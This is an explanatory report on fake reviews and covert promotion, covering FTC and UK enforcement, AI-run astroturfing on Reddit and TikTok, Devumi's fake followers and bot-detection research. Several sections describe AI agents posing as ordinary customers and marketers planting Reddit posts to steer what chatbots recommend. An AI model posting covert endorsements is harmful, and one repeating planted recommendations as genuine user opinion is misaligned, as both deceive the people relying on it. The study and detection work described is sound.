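Most of this conduct was already deceptive under Section 5, so the rule changed the penalties more than it changed what was illegal. At up to $53,088 per violation, 1,000 fake reviews could in theory cost a company $53 million. Courts would rarely award close to that much, but the potential penalty gives the FTC more leverage in settlements than it had after 2021.

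The agency used the rule slowly at first. These are the actions in which it is known to have relied on it:

| Date | Target | Conduct alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities | Testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it | A settlement banning the defendants from that business |
| December 2025 | Ten unnamed companies | Possible violations, such as rewarding staff for reviews from friends and family | Warning letters |
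| April 2026 | TruHeight, a supplement seller | Staff-written reviews, rewards for five stars, bot-run profiles | $750,000 paid |
| May 2026 | Premium Home Service, a home repair business | Reviews by staff and relatives, bought reviews, stolen photographs | Lawsuit seeking civil penalties |

Dudukovich counts the warning letters as the only significant activity before TruHeight, but DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) identifies Growth Cave as the first case to allege a violation. The letters were not findings of guilt. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) told recipients to stop any conduct that broke the rule, remove doubtful reviews from their own sites and try to have them removed elsewhere. JD Supra's *5 Star Analysis FTC Investigating Fake Google + Yelp Reviews* reports that the agency has also been issuing formal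 demands for documents, which a court can enforce.

TruHeight is the only one of the four in which the FTC alleged that bots were involved. The company sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. According to the FTC, employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on its website in customers' names, and software ran fake Facebook and Instagram profiles that commented on the company's own pages. In this trade, people typically write the reviews and bots make a page look busy.

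The FTC set a $4 million judgment against TruHeight and its two founders but suspended the rest after they paid $750,000, because they could not afford the full amount. They paid a far larger share of their judgment than Cure Encapsulations did. But the case also concerned unproven medical claims, so the payment cannot be attributed to the reviews alone. The FTC handled the case administratively, so it could not impose civil penalties, which require a court.

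The case against Premium Home Service is a better test of the rule. According to Inside Privacy, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois filed a complaint in federal court alleging that the business invented local repair firms across the country, each with a nearby address and phone number, though it employed no technicians. Its owner, staff and their relatives allegedly gave the invented firms five-star reviews, using photographs of real people who had no connection to the business.

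Two later cases involve reviews, but neither Smalley nor the AP's D'Innocenzio says whether the FTC invoked the rule. One is the suit against Digital Forensics, which allegedly also made some customers remove bad reviews before it would give them a partial refund. The other involves the fashion retailer Shein. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company agreed in November 2026 to pay that sum for redress over shipping times, customer service, cotton and reviews, without admitting liability. The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews, but the $100 million covers the whole case, and there is no separate figure for reviews.

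The rule covers only conduct after it took effect, so it could not apply to NextMed, a telehealth company whose fake reviews dated from 2022. The FTC instead added a new charge, that NextMed had acted unfairly by manipulating its ratings on a third-party review site (DLA Piper, 2025). The rule also exempts businesses that merely host reviews or that ask all their customers for them. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Announces Final Order Against AI-Enabled Review Platform Sitejabber* suggests that these exemptions might have protected Sitejabber or its clients, but the FTC had pursued Sitejabber under its general powers, for presenting ratings from people who had not yet received what they bought.

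It is also unclear how far American law applies to companies that supply the writing software. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of offering a tool that turned a few words into a detailed review full of facts the user had not provided. One customer had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. The agency reasoned that anyone who posted such text would almost certainly be publishing false information, and Rytr accepted an order.

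Two commissioners dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman. The complaint did not allege that any Rytr review had appeared online, and a user could in principle correct a draft before posting it. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside on its own initiative, citing a White House plan to remove burdens on AI. That leaves responsibility with the businesses that post or trade in fake reviews. This is defensible, but a regulator then has to find each business separately, whereas a software supplier can see a customer generating 83,000 reviews.

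### The British ban of 2025

Since 6 April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal that the reviewer was rewarded. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes, which the American rule does not require of websites that only host reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, no longer has to go to court to establish that a company has broken the law. It can now decide this itself and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

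Under the older system, Google agreed in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025 to tighten their controls and act against businesses that bought reviews. Both agreements followed investigations that had begun in 2021, and neither company paid a fine.

Under the new law the CMA has opened investigations into five companies over misleading reviews. They are the car marketplace Autotrader, the review service Feefo, the funeral company Dignity, the delivery app Just Eat and the food company Pasta Evangelists. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), an account by the CMA's head of consumer protection, reported in October 2026 that all five investigations were still open. The seven cases the CMA had settled by then were all about pricing. Cochrane warned businesses that asking staff to write reviews can break the law even if nobody is paid for them.

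## Companies and tools that post as ordinary customers

A company can open an account on a discussion forum and praise its own products as if it were a customer. This is usually called astroturfing, after a brand of artificial turf, because it fakes grassroots support. Amazon can check whether a reviewer bought the product, but a forum has no record of purchases. For years, employees and hired writers wrote the posts. More recently, start-ups have begun to sell software that finds a suitable conversation, writes the post and runs the account.

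### Posts written by hand

Lifestyle Lift, an American company that sold a small facelift, had many unhappy customers on RealSelf, a website where people compare cosmetic treatments. The company first tried to silence them by suing the site for trademark infringement because it let customers discuss the company, according to *Lifestyle Lift Settles NYAG Claim Over Fake Consumer Reviews* by Goldman, a lawyer for RealSelf. Lifestyle Lift's president also ordered employees to plant favourable reviews, according to Consumerist's *Plastic Surgery Company Agrees To Pay $300,000 For Fake Customer Reviews* (2009). ClickZ's *NY Attorney General Settles with Firm Posting Fake Web Reviews* adds that the company published phony websites.

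New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, found the instructions in internal emails. In July 2009 the company agreed to stop and pay $300,000. ABC News' *Plastic Surgery Franchise Fined for Fake Internet Reviews* (2009) described the case as reportedly the first American prosecution for astroturfing.

The FTC's first case of this kind, against Reverb Communications, cost the company much less. Reverb did public relations for video game developers. Between November 2008 and May 2009, its staff reviewed clients' games in Apple's iTunes store, giving high ratings and writing comments such as "Amazing new game" and "[Company] does it again!", according to the agency's announcement, quoted in Olshan's *First Settlement Under FTC's Endorsement Guides*. In 2010 the FTC ordered Reverb and its owner, Tracie Snitker, to remove the reviews and never again pass off staff as independent customers.

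Reverb called the matter frivolous. iMediaEthics' *PR Firm removes iTunes reviews FTC says are misleading the public* quotes Reverb's defence that seven of its 16 employees had bought the games and given their own opinions, without instructions from the company. Even if that was true, shoppers would have wanted to know that the reviewers worked for the developer's publicist, and the FTC complained that the reviews left this out.

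From 2007 to 2012, a Samsung unit in Taiwan called OpenTide hired people to post on the Mobile01 forum, according to the Taipei Times (2013). They answered criticism of Samsung's products, introduced new ones and compared them with rivals' phones, without telling readers who was paying them. Fortune (2013) reported that students also posted fake benchmark tests of a phone made by the Taiwanese company HTC and falsely said it was "constantly crashing".

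In April 2013 a website published what it said were internal documents about the scheme. Samsung Taiwan apologised on Facebook and said it had stopped posting articles on websites, and Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission opened an inquiry. The commission traced about 200 accounts, and that October it fined Samsung NT$10 million, then about $340,000, and OpenTide's subcontractor NT$50,000. Marketing Week's *Samsung fined for posting fake HTC reviews* (2013) gives the maximum fine as NT$25 million. Samsung's fine was about 0.006% of its 2012 marketing and promotion budget, which Fortune put at $5.3 billion.

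Agencies still do this work by hand. In November 2025 the video game marketing agency Trap Plan published a case study about promoting the game War Robots: Frontiers on the forum site Reddit. The agency's staff played the game, recorded clips and wrote more than 40 posts, some as if by a player who had just discovered it. Kotaku's *Company Used Fake Reddit Posts To Advertise Game, Then Deleted The Evidence* quotes the chief executive, Pavel Beresnev, boasting that most players "didn't even realize they were part of a marketing effort."

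Reddit users found the case study, and Trap Plan deleted it. Beresnev then told Kotaku that the agency had used no bots or fake accounts, and that the game's publisher had neither ordered nor approved the posts. The game hardly suffered, and PC Gamer found only one user review on the game store Steam that mentioned the campaign. As with Lifestyle Lift's emails and Samsung's leaked documents, the proof came from the company's own account of what it was doing. The posts alone would have been much weaker evidence.

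### Software that finds a thread and writes the reply

People who distrust search results often add "reddit" to a Google query, hoping to read the views of ordinary customers. Google also ranks Reddit pages highly, so one favourable comment on an old discussion can reach shoppers for years. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described ReplyGuy, a 2024 service that offered such comments automatically.

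ReplyGuy's customers typed in a company name and a web address. The tool suggested keywords, used them to find relevant posts on Reddit and Twitter, and had an AI system write replies that mentioned the product. It posted the replies from its own pool of accounts, unless the customer preferred to connect their own. Its examples included plugs for a text-to-speech product and a long comment about a debt consolidation programme. Reddit said such activity broke its rules, and it had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator had shown off.

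Astral, a later tool, worked through the browser. In a video by its founder, Savannah Feder, an AI agent looked at screenshots of Reddit, chose where to click, searched a subreddit for product managers and wrote a promotional reply. According to Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit*, Feder explained that Reddit and other sites restrict automated use of their official programming interfaces. An agent that uses the ordinary website does not need those interfaces.

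A new account that immediately recommends a product looks suspicious, so operators prepare accounts beforehand, which they call warming up. On Reddit, accounts earn points called karma when other users vote for their posts. Operators can earn karma with harmless posts or buy an old account that already has it. GreenFlux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* describes accounts that posted cat pictures and then began praising one software product. The top five posts that mentioned the product in the previous month all came from new accounts with this pattern. The blogger had no proof that the software's maker ordered the posts, and suggested that a contractor or a junior employee might be responsible.

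Those posts usually told the story of a problem that the product had solved, and they always named a competitor. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* opens with a comment much like them. Somebody had asked a skincare subreddit about one brand of spray, and a commenter apologised for not having tried it, then praised a similar spray from another company. The reply looks honest because the commenter admits not having tried the first spray, and it reaches someone already thinking of buying.

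### Writing for chatbots

Marketers now also want their comments to reach AI models. OpenAI and Google have deals to use Reddit's content, so ChatGPT or Gemini may repeat a planted recommendation as the opinion of real users. Marketers call attempts to influence such answers generative engine optimisation. In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM creates Reddit content for brands, said that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day and that Reddit had since removed some of them. The remedy was to keep posting so that there would always be something new to cite.

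The agency Just Reddit charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or $25 to $71 each at that starting price, according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a seller offering votes at two cents each, and calculated that 20 votes, costing about 40 cents, would lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. That assumes Reddit does not notice and cancel the votes.

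The volunteer moderators of a subreddit about business software banned promotional posts in June 2026. The moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers were covertly using the forum to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. That ban also stops real patients and customers from posting about those treatments there.

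### Doublespeed's invented influencers

Doublespeed, a start-up that received $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sells the same kind of deception in the form of short videos. In October 2025, 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* quoted its website's offer to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". AI generates the accounts and their posts, and a person does the last 5% of the work. The company runs the accounts on a phone farm, a collection of real phones, so that they look to platforms like ordinary people using ordinary devices.

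A hacker got into Doublespeed's system and told the company about the weakness on 31 October. He still had access in December, when he gave 404 Media a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts and showed that he could control about 1,100 phones. IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* relays the findings. About 200 of the accounts were promoting products, mostly without saying that the posts were advertisements. The others may have finished earlier promotions or may still have been warming up, a period when software scrolls, reposts and comments as a normal user would.

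One persona, Chloe Davis, was an AI-generated middle-aged woman with nearly 200 slideshows about aches and pains and how she coped with them. The last picture in each showed somebody using a massage roller made by Vibit. Another persona, who claimed to be a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the supplement industry a fraud while recommending one brand's moringa, a plant sold as a supplement. Both accounts gave viewers a person to trust and a subject they cared about, and made the product part of her story. Neither Vibit nor the supplement brand answered questions, so it is unclear what they knew.

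The leaked list has 400 accounts, fewer than press reports suggest. Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale* reports tens of thousands. The headline of Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram* places the network on Instagram, but the article says it was active only on TikTok. The leaked list is the best available count, although the hacker may not have seen everything.

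Doublespeed's customers pay $1,500 to $7,500 a month. The more expensive plan allows up to 3,000 posts, or $2.50 each if the customer uses them all. The company's founder, Zuhair Lakhani, compares this with paying students $500 to $1,000 a month to make 30 videos, according to Morgan in *How to Make Viral Content 100% Using AI in 2025*. That is about $17 to $33 a video, and Lakhani complains that students do not always post. Much of the saving therefore comes from replacing people who would have been paid to pretend to like the product.

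There seems to be no public legal case against Doublespeed or its customers over these accounts. The FTC's 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials bans endorsements by people who do not exist, and a testimonial from Chloe Davis would appear to be one.

### What the platforms did

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content, and it added labels to the Doublespeed accounts after 404 Media contacted it about them. Viewers can learn from such a label that the woman in the video is artificial, but they also need to know that a company is paying for what she recommends. The network kept operating, and 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports a second break-in, in which someone tried to make its accounts post insults about the investors.

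In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that automated accounts that follow the rules would carry an "[App]" label, and that Reddit would ask accounts showing signs of automation to confirm that a human was behind them. One such sign is how fast an account posts, according to Biometric Update. Accounts that fail the check may be restricted. Huffman said the checks would be rare, and in November Novaknown reported that Reddit still asked for proof only when it already suspected a bot.

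PPC Land (2026) sets out three kinds of check that Reddit was considering:

- A passkey, which lets somebody sign in with a fingerprint, a face scan or a security key, requires a person to do something physical. It does not show whether the same person is behind fifty other accounts.
- A biometric service such as World ID can show that an account belongs to a distinct individual without giving Reddit a name.
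- Government identity documents are a last resort, for countries such as Britain and Australia where the law requires them.

Many Reddit users opposed any compulsory identity check. Some also feared that malicious reports could force genuine members to prove themselves, since the company planned to treat other users' accusations as evidence. The objection is partly justified because bot detectors often flag real people. But checking only suspicious accounts misses the best-prepared fakes. Trap Plan's employees would pass any of the three checks, as would a person who pastes in AI-written text. Huffman chose not to ban AI-written posts across the site, though each subreddit may do so.

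Reddit says it removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. PPC Land describes that figure as long-standing, so it is not a result of the new policy. In June 2026 Huffman said that Reddit also blocked up to 23 million views of spam and cancelled nearly 2 million fake votes each day. In July the company said that its systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users were seeing 20% less spam. The Star, which carried Bloomberg's report, compares spam levels with the same quarter a year earlier. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares them with the previous three months, which would be a much faster improvement.

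These totals do not separate disguised advertising from other spam, and they do not show how many accounts had to prove they were human or how many failed. Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools. That is plausible, but Reddit has a reason to prefer that explanation because it sells advertising beside conversation it presents as human.

Volunteers still do much of the work, and made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025. Their job became harder that year, when users became able to hide their posting history. PPC Land reports that moderators saw bot farms using the feature. With that history hidden, other users could not have seen the cat pictures that exposed the software promoters. Marketers can also become moderators themselves. Ahmed said that some clients in niche industries had been cited by AI systems after creating their own subreddits.

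### Whether the posts sell anything

Nobody has a reliable count of covert promotion on Reddit. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most often wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, against 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand the share was 31%, against an expected 8%. This could be a sign of paid promotion, but enthusiasts who love one maker's knives would produce the same pattern. The accounts were on average 4.5 years old and active in 66 subreddits, similar to a comparison group, so Vijeh concluded that the data could not show who was paying.

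There is even less evidence about the effect on sales. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews made it possible to test how reviews affected sales, but there seems to have been no similar test for forum comments and short videos. Most of the available figures come from people who sell the service.

Trap Plan claimed that its posts brought 1,500 installations of War Robots: Frontiers and raised the number of people playing at once from double digits to more than 300, according to Spilled's *Marketing agency publicly brags about running deceptive astroturfing campaign*. That is about 38 installations a post, for a game that is free to install. The agency timed the posts to come before a promotion on the streaming site Twitch, which could have attracted many of the same players.

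Lakhani says that one Doublespeed client got 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts. He doesn't say how many purchases followed, and as a founder looking for customers he is probably quoting his best result. He also reports $100,000 of sales in one month from AI-generated videos, but those sales were of posters from his own TikTok shop, before Doublespeed. They are some evidence that synthetic videos can sell a cheap product, but they don't show that an invented customer sells more than an open advertisement would.

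There is better evidence that planted text can change what AI systems recommend. According to 404 Media, Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University found that content added to sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia could manipulate AI research tools. They studied the tools' answers, not whether those answers persuaded anyone to buy.

That route to customers also depends on AI companies' decisions, which marketers cannot control. The analytics firm Semrush ranks Reddit as the most cited website in AI answers, but Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell sharply in October 2025 amid concern over data from another firm, Promptwatch, that showed a steep drop in ChatGPT's citations of the site. Reddit mentions that a company had paid for shortly before the citations dropped could have lost much of their value, even if every post stayed up.

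## Fake followers and automated accounts on Twitter

A bought follower only has to raise an account's follower count, not persuade readers as a planted comment does. On Twitter, which became X in 2023, people can follow a public account without asking, and a high follower count suggests that the account's owner is worth hearing or hiring. Researchers also tested many of their bot-detection methods on Twitter.

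### Devumi's stock of followers

Devumi, a company in West Palm Beach, Florida, sold followers, likes, views and retweets. The New York Times exposed it in January 2018 in an investigation reprinted in The Irish Times as *The numbers game*. The New York Times estimated that Devumi had delivered more than 200 million Twitter followers using at least 3.5 million automated accounts, selling each account nearly 60 times on average.

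Reporters set up a test account and paid Devumi €180 for 25,000 followers. Roughly the first 10,000 looked like real people, with photographs, full names and home towns. The other 15,000 had no pictures, and their names were jumbles of letters. Devumi usually delivered its better accounts first and filled the rest of the order with cheap ones.

At least 55,000 of the accounts copied the names, photographs and other details of real Twitter users, some of them minors. A bot with the picture and biography of Jessica Rychly, a teenager in Minnesota, promoted cryptocurrency and retweeted pornography while she was still at school. The copies' account names differed from the originals by an extra letter or underscore, or by a lowercase "l" in place of a capital "I". Some people's details were used for hundreds of bots. The newspaper estimated that Devumi would earn about $30 from a copied identity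 if about 2,000 customers bought it.

Devumi does not seem to have made the bots itself. Wholesale sites such as Peakerr sold 1,000 English-language accounts with photographs for just over a dollar, and Devumi charged $17 for the same number. Large orders were cheaper per follower. Engadget's *New York settles with company selling fake social media followers* (2019) gives a price of $3,997 for 500,000, or about 0.8 cents each.

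At that rate 100,000 followers cost about $800, while an influencer with that many earned around €1,600 for one promotional tweet. One such job could repay the purchase if the advertiser did not look closely at the followers. The evidence that buyers profited is anecdotal. A pornographer told the Times that his followers had more than paid for themselves, but a freelancer who had bought them for a modelling agency called them "a total scam" that did nothing for engagement.

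The Times worked from thousands of Devumi's internal records. *The Follower Factory* (Online Journalism Awards, 2018), which carries the newspaper's own description of the project, explains that Times staff wrote software to identify the customers and map the fake accounts. Public data alone could have shown that someone's followers looked fake, but not who had paid for them. Twitter gave this uncertainty as one reason it did not usually suspend suspected buyers. Some celebrities blamed employees or agents for the orders.

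### What the settlements cost the owner

New York's attorney general opened an investigation the day the article appeared, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Twitter and the Bots*. Proskauer's *In Groundbreaking Settlements, Attorneys General Find Fake Social Media Engagement Illegal* (2019) reports that Devumi's resulting settlements with New York and Florida in January 2019 were the first in the United States to find the sale of fake engagement illegal. The FTC settled with Devumi and its owner, German Calas, that October.

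| | New York | Florida | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $50,000, for the cost of the inquiry | $50,000, for costs | $250,000 of a $2.5 million judgment |
| Main ban | Selling invented people's engagement as real | Using people's details without consent; selling bots as people | Selling social media influence to users of other companies' platforms |

The Florida Attorney General's *Company Selling Fake Twitter Followers Permanently Banned* (2019) announces a lifetime ban, but the terms it lists forbid only passing bots off as people. Under those terms, Devumi could apparently still have sold bots that were openly labeled as bots, though the FTC's ban prohibited this too.

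The FTC alleged that Devumi had given its customers the means to deceive others, such as clients choosing a speaker or a financial adviser. It was awkward to call the customers themselves the victims, because many knew or suspected what they were buying. The agency later also accused Rytr, the AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to deceive. In the Devumi complaint, the FTC counted more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and 32,000 for YouTube views, and alleged that the sales stopped only after it sent a formal demand for information.

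The $2.5 million judgment matched what the business had paid Calas between 2014 and 2018. The FTC agreed to suspend the rest once he had paid $250,000, but the full amount would become due if he had misstated his finances. With the payments to the two states, the total was $350,000. The Star's *New York settles with sellers of fake online followers, likes* (2019) puts the revenue of Devumi and Calas's related companies at about $15 million from 2015 to 2017, so the authorities collected a little over 2% of it. Devumi probably kept a good part of that revenue as profit, because it resold followers at many times the wholesale price.

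The two state settlements did not resolve whether buying followers was legal. The FTC's 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials covers buyers as well as sellers.

### Scoring one account at a time

Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer, the scoring tool behind many studies of Twitter bots, in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot, as Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe. It works as follows:

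1. It downloads the account's profile, its latest 200 tweets and recent tweets that mention it.
2. It turns them into more than 1,000 measurements, called features, such as how regularly the account posts, which words it uses and how many accounts it follows.
3. It passes the features to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that the researchers trained on accounts already labelled as bots or people.
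4. Each tree votes, and the share that vote "bot" becomes the raw score.

The most informative feature for identifying fake followers is the ratio of accounts they follow to accounts that follow them. A Devumi bot might follow 2,000 customers, few of whom had any reason to follow it back.

Botometer's early versions had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, according to *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a review by the tool's developers. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Researchers cannot tell from a high AUC which score should count as a bot, or how many of the accounts above that score will be people.

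A score of 0.6 means that 60% of the trees classified the account as a bot, not that the account has a 60% chance of being one, as users often assume. Version 3 added an estimate of that probability, which allows for the rarity of bots by assuming that they make up 15% of all accounts.

The tool also has trouble with unfamiliar bots. When the developers trained a classifier on one collection of accounts and tested it on another, the AUC often fell, sometimes to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that people behave fairly alike but that each kind of bot behaves differently. Version 4 therefore has a separate classifier for each kind. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) lists six kinds: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, astroturf accounts, financial bots and others. Another classifier recognises people, and the result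 comes from whichever classifier is most confident.

### The critics and the developers' reply

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer, a bot-detection tool, on politicians, openly labelled bots and accounts from the developers' own training data. The AUC was 0.85 overall, 0.93 for American politicians and bots, and only 0.76 for German politicians and bots. They then simulated a population with 15% bots and counted every account scoring above 0.76, a cut-off from an earlier study, as a bot. This method found only 20% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were people. Over three months, 27% of one group of bots scored above the cut-off at some times and below it at others.

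Gallwitz and Kreil found that in April 2018 the bot-detection tool Botometer gave 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a bot score above the midpoint of its scale. A year later the figure was 0.4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had added Congress to the training data.

They also repeated a study that had counted 9.9% of the followers of German political parties as bots in 2017. When they used the same cut-off in 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8%. They looked closely at 109 of the flagged accounts and judged none to be a bot. More than 20 had tweeted only once, and the tool gave almost any new account a near-maximum score after its first tweet. They also checked 121 supposed bots from a study of tweets about vaccines. They found that 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician and a World Health Organization veteran.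 The other five used harmless automation.

The problem they raise with how researchers count bots is harder to fix than any single error. A researcher has to choose a cut-off for calling an account a bot, and the right cut-off depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Botometer's assumption that 15% of accounts are bots came from an estimate by an earlier version of Botometer.

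Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, replied to these criticisms. Two of them, Yang and Menczer, helped to develop Botometer. They made several points against Gallwitz and Kreil:

- Botometer's developers define a bot as any account that is at least partly automated, but the critics counted accounts that automatically repost from other services as human.
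- Members of Congress and Nobel laureates are unusual users, often with staff who post through special software.
- The critics checked only 0.04% of the flagged followers, in a different set of accounts from the original study, and treated suspended accounts as human.
- They condemned the whole field after testing one tool, and ignored methods that look at groups of accounts.

The argument about definitions is fair for the reposting accounts, but it does not explain why the tool flagged people who had tweeted once or doctors who typed their own tweets. After the developers suggested that some of the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged used automation, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked them and found a trace of it in only one. The 0.04% matters less than the complaint suggests, because a sample's reliability depends mainly on its size, not on the share of the population it covers.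 If none of 109 well-spread accounts is a bot, the true share among the flagged accounts is probably below 3%. But the result applies only to the followers of 2019, and it depends on the critics' labels.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Cresci and colleagues also recommend checking a sample of results by hand, and they argue that no training set of bots can be complete, because researchers know only the bots that have been caught. Neither group of critics tested purchased followers separately. Botometer may do better on them, since its training data included some.

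### The fox8 network

In 2023 Botometer failed on a group of commercial accounts that used ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used to begin a refusal. Operators who posted the model's output without reading it would sometimes post these refusals too. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts belonged to people quoting or joking about ChatGPT. In a sample of 100, about three quarters were likely human.

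Some of the remaining accounts that had posted the leaked phrases kept linking to the same three websites, fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Yang and Menczer collected every account that linked to any of them, 1,140 in all, and named the network fox8.

The accounts promoted cryptocurrency and used selfies stolen from Instagram and elsewhere. Most were more than seven years old, perhaps because the operator had bought or taken over dormant accounts. The websites looked like news outlets, but they copied their articles from real ones, named no editors and used pop-ups to urge visitors to install suspicious software. All three web addresses were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023. The study did not establish who ran the network or how much it earned, though the pop-ups suggest that the operator wanted access to visitors' computers as well as traffic to the sites.

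The 1,205 tweets that exposed the bots partly reveal the operator's instructions. In 81% of them, ChatGPT refused to write something harmful or hateful, and in 12% its output stated that it could not do a task such as browsing Twitter. Hostile requests are over-represented because ordinary requests produced tweets that did not stand out.

With the cutoff at the midpoint of its scale, Botometer rated almost all of the bots as human. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT existed, and the bots posted a believable mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. Even experts could not easily tell whether an individual account was a bot.

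Tools that look for AI-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave nearly all the tweets scores close to zero. OpenAI's detector was more useful when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84. When they tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815, or 41%. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector was unreliable on short tweets, scoring both "thank you" and "amen" above 60 out of 100. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

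The phrase search worked because the models were new and this operator was careless, but Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter out refusals or switch to models without safeguards.

### Finding accounts that act together

The fox8 accounts were ordinary individually, but their connections with each other were unusual. On average, each followed about 13 others in the network, and a pair of them was more than 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair in a comparison group of people interested in AI. Yang and Menczer thought a method designed to find coordinated accounts could have detected them, although they did not run one.

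SynchroTrap is a method of this kind that Facebook has used in practice. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, explain how it compares accounts:

1. It records each action with its time and its object, such as the page an account liked or the internet address it used to log in.
2. It treats two accounts' actions as matching if they involve the same object within a set period.
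3. It divides the number of matching actions by the number of distinct actions the two accounts took between them.
4. It links pairs that stay similar over time and flags large clusters of linked accounts.

If two accounts each liked 20 pages, and 16 of the pages were the same and liked at about the same times, their similarity would be 16 ÷ 24, or 67%. Two strangers with the same tastes would seldom score close to that, because they would like the pages at different times.

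Facebook and Instagram ran SynchroTrap on five kinds of activity, including follows on Instagram. In one month it found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts, and staff who checked samples put its precision above 99%. Nobody could measure its recall because the number of fakes it missed was unknown. The method is well suited to catching sellers of followers, because thousands of their accounts have to follow the same customer soon after an order. Sellers might avoid detection by spreading the follows over months, but customers would have to wait. The method is less useful against an operator who has only a handful of accounts or gives each account different work.

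SybilRank, described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012), uses friendships instead of actions to find fake accounts. It relies on the assumption that fakes can easily befriend one another but persuade few real people to accept them. Staff give a quantity of trust to some accounts they know to be genuine. Each account then passes its trust to its friends in equal shares, and the process repeats for a limited number of rounds. Because few friendships connect the real users to the fakes, little trust has reached the fakes when the process stops. The software divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts gain no advantage, and staff inspect the lowest-ranked accounts.

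Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users, tried SybilRank. Around 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts Tuenti's staff inspected after user reports. The number of fake accounts SybilRank missed was unknown.

SybilRank suits networks where both people must agree to a friendship. On Twitter, a bot can follow anyone, and some people follow back out of politeness. Accounts in the fox8 botnet had 74 followers on average, about 60 of them from outside the botnet, so the accounts were less isolated than the method assumes. Some of those outside followers may have been other bots.

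### What the platforms did with these methods

Facebook later combined the two approaches. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu et al., 2021) describes a classifier that scores an account partly by the features of its friends and of their friends. An operator can easily change a profile photograph but has much less control over what hundreds of connected accounts do. By Facebook's own estimate, the system reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what its other methods achieved. Unlike the company's removal totals, this figure reflects the fake accounts that remain.

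Twitter's rules banned buying engagement and following accounts in bulk, according to Social Media Today. In December 2017, the company identified an average of 6.4 million suspicious accounts a week. But it did not actively check whether accounts impersonated other users, and, according to the Times, it did not require everyone who signed up to pass an anti-spam test. Its algorithms flagged the account impersonating Rychly only after it had promoted Devumi's customers for almost two years. Former employees said the security team had long concentrated on abuse by real users. Critics pointed out that deleting bots would also have reduced the user numbers that investors watched.

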